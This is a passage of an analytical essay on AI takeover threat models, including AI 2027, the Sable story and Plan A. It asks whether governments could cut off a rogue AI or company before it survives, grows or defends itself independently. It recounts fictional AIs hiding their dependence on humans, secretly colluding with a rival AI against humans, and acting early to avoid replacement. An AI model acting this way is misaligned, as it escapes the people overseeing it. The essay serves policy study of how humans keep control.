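Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the sequence. In the late 2020s the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and move those to data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI improve under a shared ceiling, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Around 2040, once confident that the AI systems share human values, the two countries give the systems final control over such things as nuclear weapons.

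This scenario is slower than the others, but still fast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that its economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and that countries then limit growth to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The fastest growth takes place in special economic zones, as in *AI 2027*, but here all the participating countries monitor them. Without a shared limit, an economy growing at 150% a year would, after ten years, be about nine times as large as a rival that started at the same size and grew at 100%.

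AI systems may therefore stop needing most human workers in the mid-2030s. A cutoff would still work, because governments decide who gets chips and can shut down the data centres. Under the plan, a cutoff would remain possible even if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres built since the agreement, because otherwise a renewed race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If computing power had doubled every year for five years, destroying the new data centres would remove 97% of it.

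### Two ways to reach independence

| Scenario | Threshold crossed first | How long AI depends on people | Last good chance for a cutoff | How the dependence is hidden or made acceptable | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Influence, around the end of 2027 | About two more years | December 2027 | High wages, growth and trusted advice | Factories make a million robots a month within a year |
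| Clymer | Survival, at prepared bases | Less than two years, apart from recruited helpers | Before U3 spreads beyond its developer | Secrecy, then war | A few bases can keep going without world industry |
| Sable | Influence, within about a year of release | About three years | About five months after release | Secrecy, then a disaster in which people need AI | Molecular machines can copy themselves |
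| *Plan A* | None before about 2040, by design | Labour until the mid-2030s; chips until about 2040 | About 2040 | Governments agree to it openly | Dangerous AI continues to need many chips |

In *AI 2027*, the AI keeps humans cooperating until robots can do their work. It takes few risks, because people keep supplying it and it can test its robots before relying on them. Heninger's argument that a prudent AI would wait fits this story well. Outsiders have physical leverage over the AI for years, but they have to recognise the danger while AI is making them richer.

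U3 and Sable act before they have enough robots to do without human workers. U3 gives up most of the world's industry and relies on its bases, while Sable keeps much of the workforce alive until robots, and later molecular machines, can replace it. Acting early makes it harder for governments to respond, but a mistake could leave the AI without electricity or spare parts.

An AI might still take that risk if it feared a rival would replace it. Sable acts because military laboratories may build a competitor. Agent-5 also has a Chinese rival, but the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans, which lets both wait. The choice between the two approaches may therefore depend as much on competition between AI systems as on the number of robots.

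### Can factories make a million robots a month?

Twelve million robots a year is 750 times the number of humanoids that factories made in 2025. It also exceeds the ten million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030, two years after the scenario reaches twelve million.

The number is less extreme if many of the robots are drones or wheeled machines, which factories already make by the million every month, but these can't replace electricians or miners. Twelve million humanoids would need about 24 times as many precision gears as the world now makes. That is within the range Denain and Rivière consider possible, though probably not in a single year. Superintelligent managers and robots that build robots would speed up production, but the end of 2028 still looks at least a year or two too early.

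Magnets would be another problem. If half of the humanoids were American, they would need 12,000 to 27,000 tonnes of magnets a year, while all the plants outside China make about 18,000. In the story, the Chinese AI might keep deliveries going because it has an understanding with Agent-5. If Chinese officials still made the decision, an arms race would give them an obvious reason to refuse.

The later steps are easier to believe if the factories reach a million robots a month. *AI 2027* depicts economic growth speeding up about 30-fold over a few years, which would shorten the economy's doubling time from twenty years to seven to eight months. If robot output grew at that pace from the end of 2028, factories would make about 45 million more robots by mid-2030. This might be enough to replace the tens of millions of workers in Cotra and Lee's estimate if the robots were as capable and durable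 as people.

The scenario's own support for a doubling time of about one year is weaker. It notes that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, but a car factory can't make another car factory. It also cites Forethought's work on the industrial explosion, so its estimate is not independent of Forethought's.

### Objections from readers, and the replies

In an online discussion in 2026, a reader asked the forecasters whether the physical growth they predicted relied on several things going right together. Investors would have to keep paying for data centres, power and chipmaking would have to expand on time, and robots would have to learn to build mines and factories reliably. The forecasters replied that these bottlenecks exist but aren't severe enough to prevent that growth. They also expected capable robots to follow soon after AI automates its own research, because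 both depend on more intelligent software.

Another reader, who had spent a lot of time in industrial plants, rejected that last step. This reader argued that even folding sheet metal is very hard for a machine to learn, and that many seemingly basic jobs need an expert in that trade. Permits, raw materials and transport would add years, in this reader's view. The reader also pointed out that SpaceX, founded in 2002, took far longer to reach the stock market than software companies of the same age.

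Better AI would probably make existing robots more useful, as Binder's evidence suggests, but the forecasters' reply doesn't explain how factories would get enough gears and magnets, or how a construction crew would get a permit sooner. In *AI 2027*, governments waive the permit rules, so influence again comes before physical growth.

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about the Sable story. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible story. Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent soon after its first test, which would have let them leave out the robots. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, and that many other routes lead to the same end. They also present the ending as their best guess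 about what is physically possible.

They compare the situation to playing against a strong chess program, which will predictably win even though nobody can predict its moves. This is a good answer to someone who finds the barn full of robots implausible, but a weaker answer to doubts about physical dependence, because both chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a newly escaped AI has no factories.

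How quickly a superintelligence could develop the molecular machines matters most. If it took a week, Sable's earlier need for workers would hardly matter. If it took decades, as Lee suspects, Sable would have to rely on ordinary robots and would face the same limits on gears, magnets and chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a video version of the story that replaces several of Sable's invented abilities with those of scaled-up current models. That makes the escape easier to believe but doesn't change how plausible the molecular machines are.

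### Objections to *Plan A*

Semafor reported in July that critics who favour faster AI development had dismissed the fear behind *Plan A*. As a safeguard, the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each country could easily destroy the other's. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed sites would tempt governments to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them in response to a false alarm. Unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack, an exposed data centre does not give its owner time to wait.

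Kokotajlo argues that without the arrangement, computing power would accumulate and make any later race more dangerous. Friedman's objection doesn't remove that danger, but it shows that a cutoff can be too easy. A side that could destroy its rival's chips while keeping its own might be tempted to strike first.

A participant in an online discussion of *AI 2040* suggested restricting the supply of computing instead, while letting algorithms improve more freely, and thought this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. A reply ranked the idea among about five plans that could compete with the published one. Restricting supply would leave fewer chips to destroy if the agreement failed, but a small hidden stock would matter more.

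Under *Plan A*, if the monitored stock doubled every year and the number of hidden chips stayed constant, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.05% after five years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters estimate a secret project on those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Another reader objected that researchers might find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, and data-centre controls would then come too late. A reply pointed out that *Plan A* also tries to slow the development of new algorithms, though it doesn't ban researchers from sharing their ideas. The plan's most important physical assumption is that a superhuman AI needs more than modest hardware. If a few thousand ordinary processors were enough, as they are for Sable's first independent copy, governments could control nearly all the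 world's chips and still fail to stop a dangerous project.

### How the forecasters' dates have moved

The dates in *AI 2027* were never firm predictions. When it was published in April 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence in the estimates behind it, but the median estimates were somewhat later. Under these estimates, the software progress described for 2027 might also happen up to five times faster or slower. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began.

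Their estimates first moved later, then earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028, and Lifland's estimate moved by a similar amount. In July, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In a later update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

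Recent evidence fits the early software steps in AI 2027 fairly well. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve two to three times as fast in January 2027. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was also two to three times. There is no comparable evidence yet for the physical steps, because the scenario's special economic zones appear only after superintelligence.

If superintelligence arrives in 2030, as *Plan A* expects without government action, and the later events in *AI 2027* follow at the same intervals, factories would make a million robots a month around 2031 and the takeover would come in 2032 or 2033. But the robot industry would have more time to grow before superintelligence. If humanoid output doubled every year from its 2025 level, it would be about 64,000 in 2027 and 512,000 in 2030. Reaching a million a month, or 12 million a year, would then require a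 23-fold increase from the 2030 level, rather than a 188-fold increase from the 2027 level. A software delay would give outsiders more time before superintelligence but could shorten the time between superintelligence and the AI's physical independence.

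## Whether outsiders could act before the thresholds are crossed

Outsiders who want to stop a project have to notice what it is doing, decide to respond, and wait for their response to take effect. They succeed only if all of this takes less time than the project needs to cross the threshold they care about:

time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time for the project to cross

Outsiders may be able to act before one threshold but not another, because they would use different means at each. They can keep a project from surviving alone by withholding fuel and spare parts, which works within weeks if the project has small stocks. Keeping it from growing alone requires withholding chipmaking machines, which works slowly. Once the project can grow alone, outsiders have nothing left to withhold and would have to attack it to stop it.

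A hypothetical company needs a year to store enough fuel and parts to survive a supply cutoff, eight years to build a complete chip industry, and two more years to learn to protect it. The figures below are in months. The last row starts when the company crosses the growth threshold.

| Threshold | Response | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Total | Company crosses after | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
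| Survival | Withhold fuel and parts | 9 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 12 | No |
| Growth | Withhold chipmaking machines | 9 | 6 | 24 | 39 | 96 | Yes |
| Defence | Attack the sites | 9 | 18 | 1 | 28 | 24 | No |

The outsiders have nearly five years to spare before the growth threshold, but they must decide by the end of the sixth year because withholding the machines takes two years to work. If AI cut the company's eight years to three, the outsiders would have only three months to decide. They take six months in the table, so they would be too late.

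### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the others, Davidson set aside military intervention, so the essay is mainly about how fast a leader could grow if nobody attacked it.

Its main argument is that AI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger. Today a country can't turn its output into more workers. With capable AI and robots it could, and the extra workers would produce still more output. In Davidson's illustration, a country's output after *t* years is

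Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and *k* sets the pace. An economy twice as large then grows at twice the rate. Suppose two economies that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of world output, and *k* is 1/600. The larger one has 67% after five years, 86% after nine and 98% shortly before the tenth. (The formula then goes to infinity, which no real economy can do.)

Trade weakens this argument. If countries trade freely, the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To stay ahead, a leader would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if American output did so relative to everyone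 else's, the share would be 73%, close to the 70% Davidson gives. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

A leading country's share of world output could pass half quickly. If American output doubled every year while output elsewhere grew by 20% a year, the American share would rise from a quarter to a half in just over two years.

Davidson then considers the objection that no country makes everything its economy needs, such as roads, robots and EUV machines. A leader that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more chips. Davidson replies that the leader might accept the loss of output. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also stop trading gradually, so that its output never fell. Threatening to stop might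 even be enough, because a country able to stop trading could demand better terms.

An economy that doubled every year would recover from a threefold loss in about 19 months. At today's rate of roughly one doubling every 30 years, recovery would take nearly half a century. Davidson's reply therefore works only once growth has become very fast.

The threefold loss is also an assumption, and the conclusion depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only a third. The leader's share falls to 43%. That could happen if the others kept the chip factories and toolmakers. But the others could also lose more than the leader, because they would lose access to its AI. And a country that couldn't replace an essential input could lose much more than two-thirds.

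Davidson takes copying more seriously than he takes either of these objections. Followers can take apart a robot they have bought, or train their own AI on the answers of a system they pay to use. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson doubts that the United States would do so unless a small group had seized power or an American-led bloc was trying to outgrow authoritarian states. Kokotajlo thinks copying would be too slow to help followers who had only human engineers if the leader's technology improved a hundred times as fast as usual. Davidson, though, had imagined followers with good AI of their own.

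Kokotajlo claims that even a small country with a head start could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. The rest of the world can affect whether that condition holds, and would do better to act early, before its share of world output shrinks. An embargo by countries with 75% of world output closes off more suppliers than one by countries with 40%.

### A company with nine months

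Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying up most of the chips or sabotaging its rivals. It would then have to own more productive capital than everyone else before a rival caught up.

The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. Davidson generously supposed that the company had acquired $1 trillion and had nine months left before it lost its monopoly. To reach $400 trillion, its capital would have to double 8.6 times, or about once a month. Davidson expected a doubling to take about a year when AI first reached human level. At that rate the company would need about 8.6 years, so Davidson bet that it would not catch up in time.

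In a later note in the essay, Davidson makes the company's success more plausible by starting the nine months after a software intelligence explosion, when the company would have much better AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots. In discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson suggested that the most likely version has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital and monthly doublings that get faster, but still thinks the company would probably fail.

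How much time outsiders have to act depends almost entirely on whether the company's growth accelerates. With a constant doubling time of one month, its $250 billion becomes $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of what the rest of the world has. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the company passes $400 trillion in about five and a half months.

A cutoff would no longer stop a company that owned one complete set of the industries it needs, even if the company were still smaller than the rest of the world economy. If that took $10 trillion of capital, about twice what American manufacturing had in 2022, a company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every year would get there in 3.3 years. Outsiders who planned around the 8.6-year figure would be more than five years too late.

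### Software is easy to hide, and factories are not

A project might cross the thresholds before outsiders act because they can't see its software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could disagree about how strong the same project is.

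AI progress has already surprised outside governments on a small scale. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Jason Ross Arnold uses the case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) to argue that governments rely too heavily on counting chips and data centres. They could miss a better algorithm, or mistake an innocent purchase for a dangerous one. A large Chinese purchase of advanced chips, for example, might only be for a national cloud service.

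Governments may also want the project to win. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. The host government's attitude matters most because that government can act fastest, for example by cutting the power or closing a site. If it supports the project, foreign governments can still stop deliveries of chips and machines, but this takes months or years to work. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in building a robot economy. If they do, the states that build fastest could also be the hardest for outsiders to influence.

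The argument that outsiders could act in time depends on physical industry. Mines and chip factories take years to build, and a large robot industry would need many big factories. Nobody can build these in secret, and few projects could build them all in one country. Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if American AI leads, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. Many governments would therefore have some of these sites within reach.

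Each side is right about a different threshold. Outsiders are likely to act too late if what they fear requires only software and the chips a project already has, especially if software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. A project can also cross the survival threshold without attracting much attention, since storing spare parts looks like ordinary caution. But crossing the growth threshold takes years of visible construction, so outsiders will probably notice in time unless superintelligent systems find a way to do without ordinary factories.

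The defence threshold is the hardest to judge. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having an economy twice the size of a rival's could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. In the two-economy example, the leader has twice the other's output after five years. If Davidson and MacAskill are right, a leader could become too strong to attack long before it had outgrown everyone else.

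### How fast governments decide

In June 2026 the American government restricted an AI developer within hours. A US company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and use it to find and exploit software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected organisations. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

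According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test new models before release.

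The order stopped sales of two models but did not affect Anthropic's chips or power, so it was not a supply cutoff. The order is still the best recent evidence of how fast a government can decide. The Commerce Secretary could act alone, and the order concerned one American company that obeyed at once. The government did not have to persuade foreign suppliers or seize a site.

It also acted on a doubtful legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three earlier opinions it had said that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued. A sufficiently alarmed government may therefore act before the courts rule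 on whether it can, but a project with good lawyers might get a judge to suspend the order.

If Anthropic is right about the evidence, acting quickly made the decision less accurate. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a false alarm. A chip embargo that ended after 18 days would barely interrupt a project's growth, and false alarms would make later embargoes harder to justify.

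Decisions that need several governments take much longer. The United States took more than five years to get from blacklisting Huawei to restricting high-bandwidth memory, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile it. Washington had noticed the problem years earlier, but adding controls one at a time and negotiating with allies slowed its response.

### Threatening sabotage

A single government could save time by threatening to sabotage a rival's project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to total dominance through superintelligence. If every state expects this, the threat should deter them all from seeking such dominance. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

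Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. The saboteur would start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. The trigger for sabotage should be fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement.

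Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that leading projects are easy targets. Their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, their security is lax, and powerful states could block their chip supplies for months or years. A project could protect itself, but spending money and time on protection would slow its research.

Critics doubt that states could act in time. David Abecassis has argued that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Their view is better supported for now, because training a new model takes about three months. But if a rival needed a year to succeed and intelligence agencies took nine months to notice, states would have only three months to make a decision that might start a war.

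Arnold fears uncertainty could also make states act too early. If each side believes the other will attack once it gets close, each has a reason to attack first. Espionage adds to the danger because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress also help the spy's country catch up.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND make a different criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Any chance that the sabotage will fail is then a reason to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the rival towards less risky research and make it spend money on protection. Their answer concedes part of the criticism, but a policy that only slows a project can still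 be worth having if outsiders need time to agree on an embargo.

Sabotage alone causes a modest delay. If a project's computing power quadruples every year, destroying half of its chips sets it back by six months. If suppliers also refuse to replace the destroyed ones, the loss lasts until the project can make its own chips.

Other critics want a clearer trigger. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence needs a red line that the other side understands and a threat that it believes, and that the proposal does not yet meet the necessary conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is useful. They note that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. A vague line may well discourage a rival from going near it, but it also delays a decision,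 because officials would have to argue during the crisis about whether the rival had crossed it.

Sabotage may also stop working as projects become better protected. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if leading projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. As a project approached the defence threshold, its rivals would lose their milder options first. They would then have to bomb it or leave it alone, and they probably wouldn't bomb a nuclear power.

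Some RAND researchers prefer to prepare for rapid progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and assurances over threats of preventive war. Resilience would limit the damage if outsiders acted too late, but it would make American projects harder for anyone else to stop. Restraint depends on both sides wanting it, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which leaves some room for an agreement.

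### Signs to watch

Outsiders can shorten the time to notice by tracking a few physical signs.

| Sign | Where it stands | What should cause alarm |
|---|---|---|
| People the AI industry still needs | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | A fall towards a million, or a project that could keep its whole workforce after a cutoff |
| Automation of chip factories | Routine work largely automated, Lee thinks; people do the repairs | A factory that runs for months with robots doing the repairs |
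| Robot output | About 16,000 humanoids in 2025 | Robots doing most of the work in robot and parts factories |
| Stockpiles | Chinese buyers stored foreign memory chips in 2024 | Purchases of fuel, chips, magnets or spare parts far above current use |
| Sites under single control | xAI generates much of its own power; Terafab has no commercial output | One owner or state controlling power, chips, memory and robot production |

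The number of people still needed is the most informative sign, because it reflects progress in every industry, but nobody publishes it regularly. Robot output is easier to count but less informative, since factories can make many robots before the robots can replace an electrician. Stockpiles are the most ambiguous sign, because a company that fears an embargo buys the same goods as one that plans to provoke an embargo. Several signs together are stronger evidence than any one of them, particularly if a project stores spare parts, takes over its suppliers and stops selling its best technology abroad.

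Outsiders also have to start acting while the number of robots is well below the level they fear. Suppose a cutoff takes effect 39 months after the first sign, as in the growth example. If the number of robots doubles every year, it will grow about ninefold in that time, so outsiders should start to act at roughly a tenth of the number they consider dangerous. If it doubles every six months, they should start at about a ninetieth, when most people would still think the robots harmless.

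Governments could save the most time by agreeing beforehand on what they will do when a sign appears. In the invented example, they took six months to decide and acted four months too late to stop the company from becoming self-sufficient. If they had already agreed on a response and needed only a month to check the facts, the cutoff would have taken effect after 11 months, one month before the company's stores were full.
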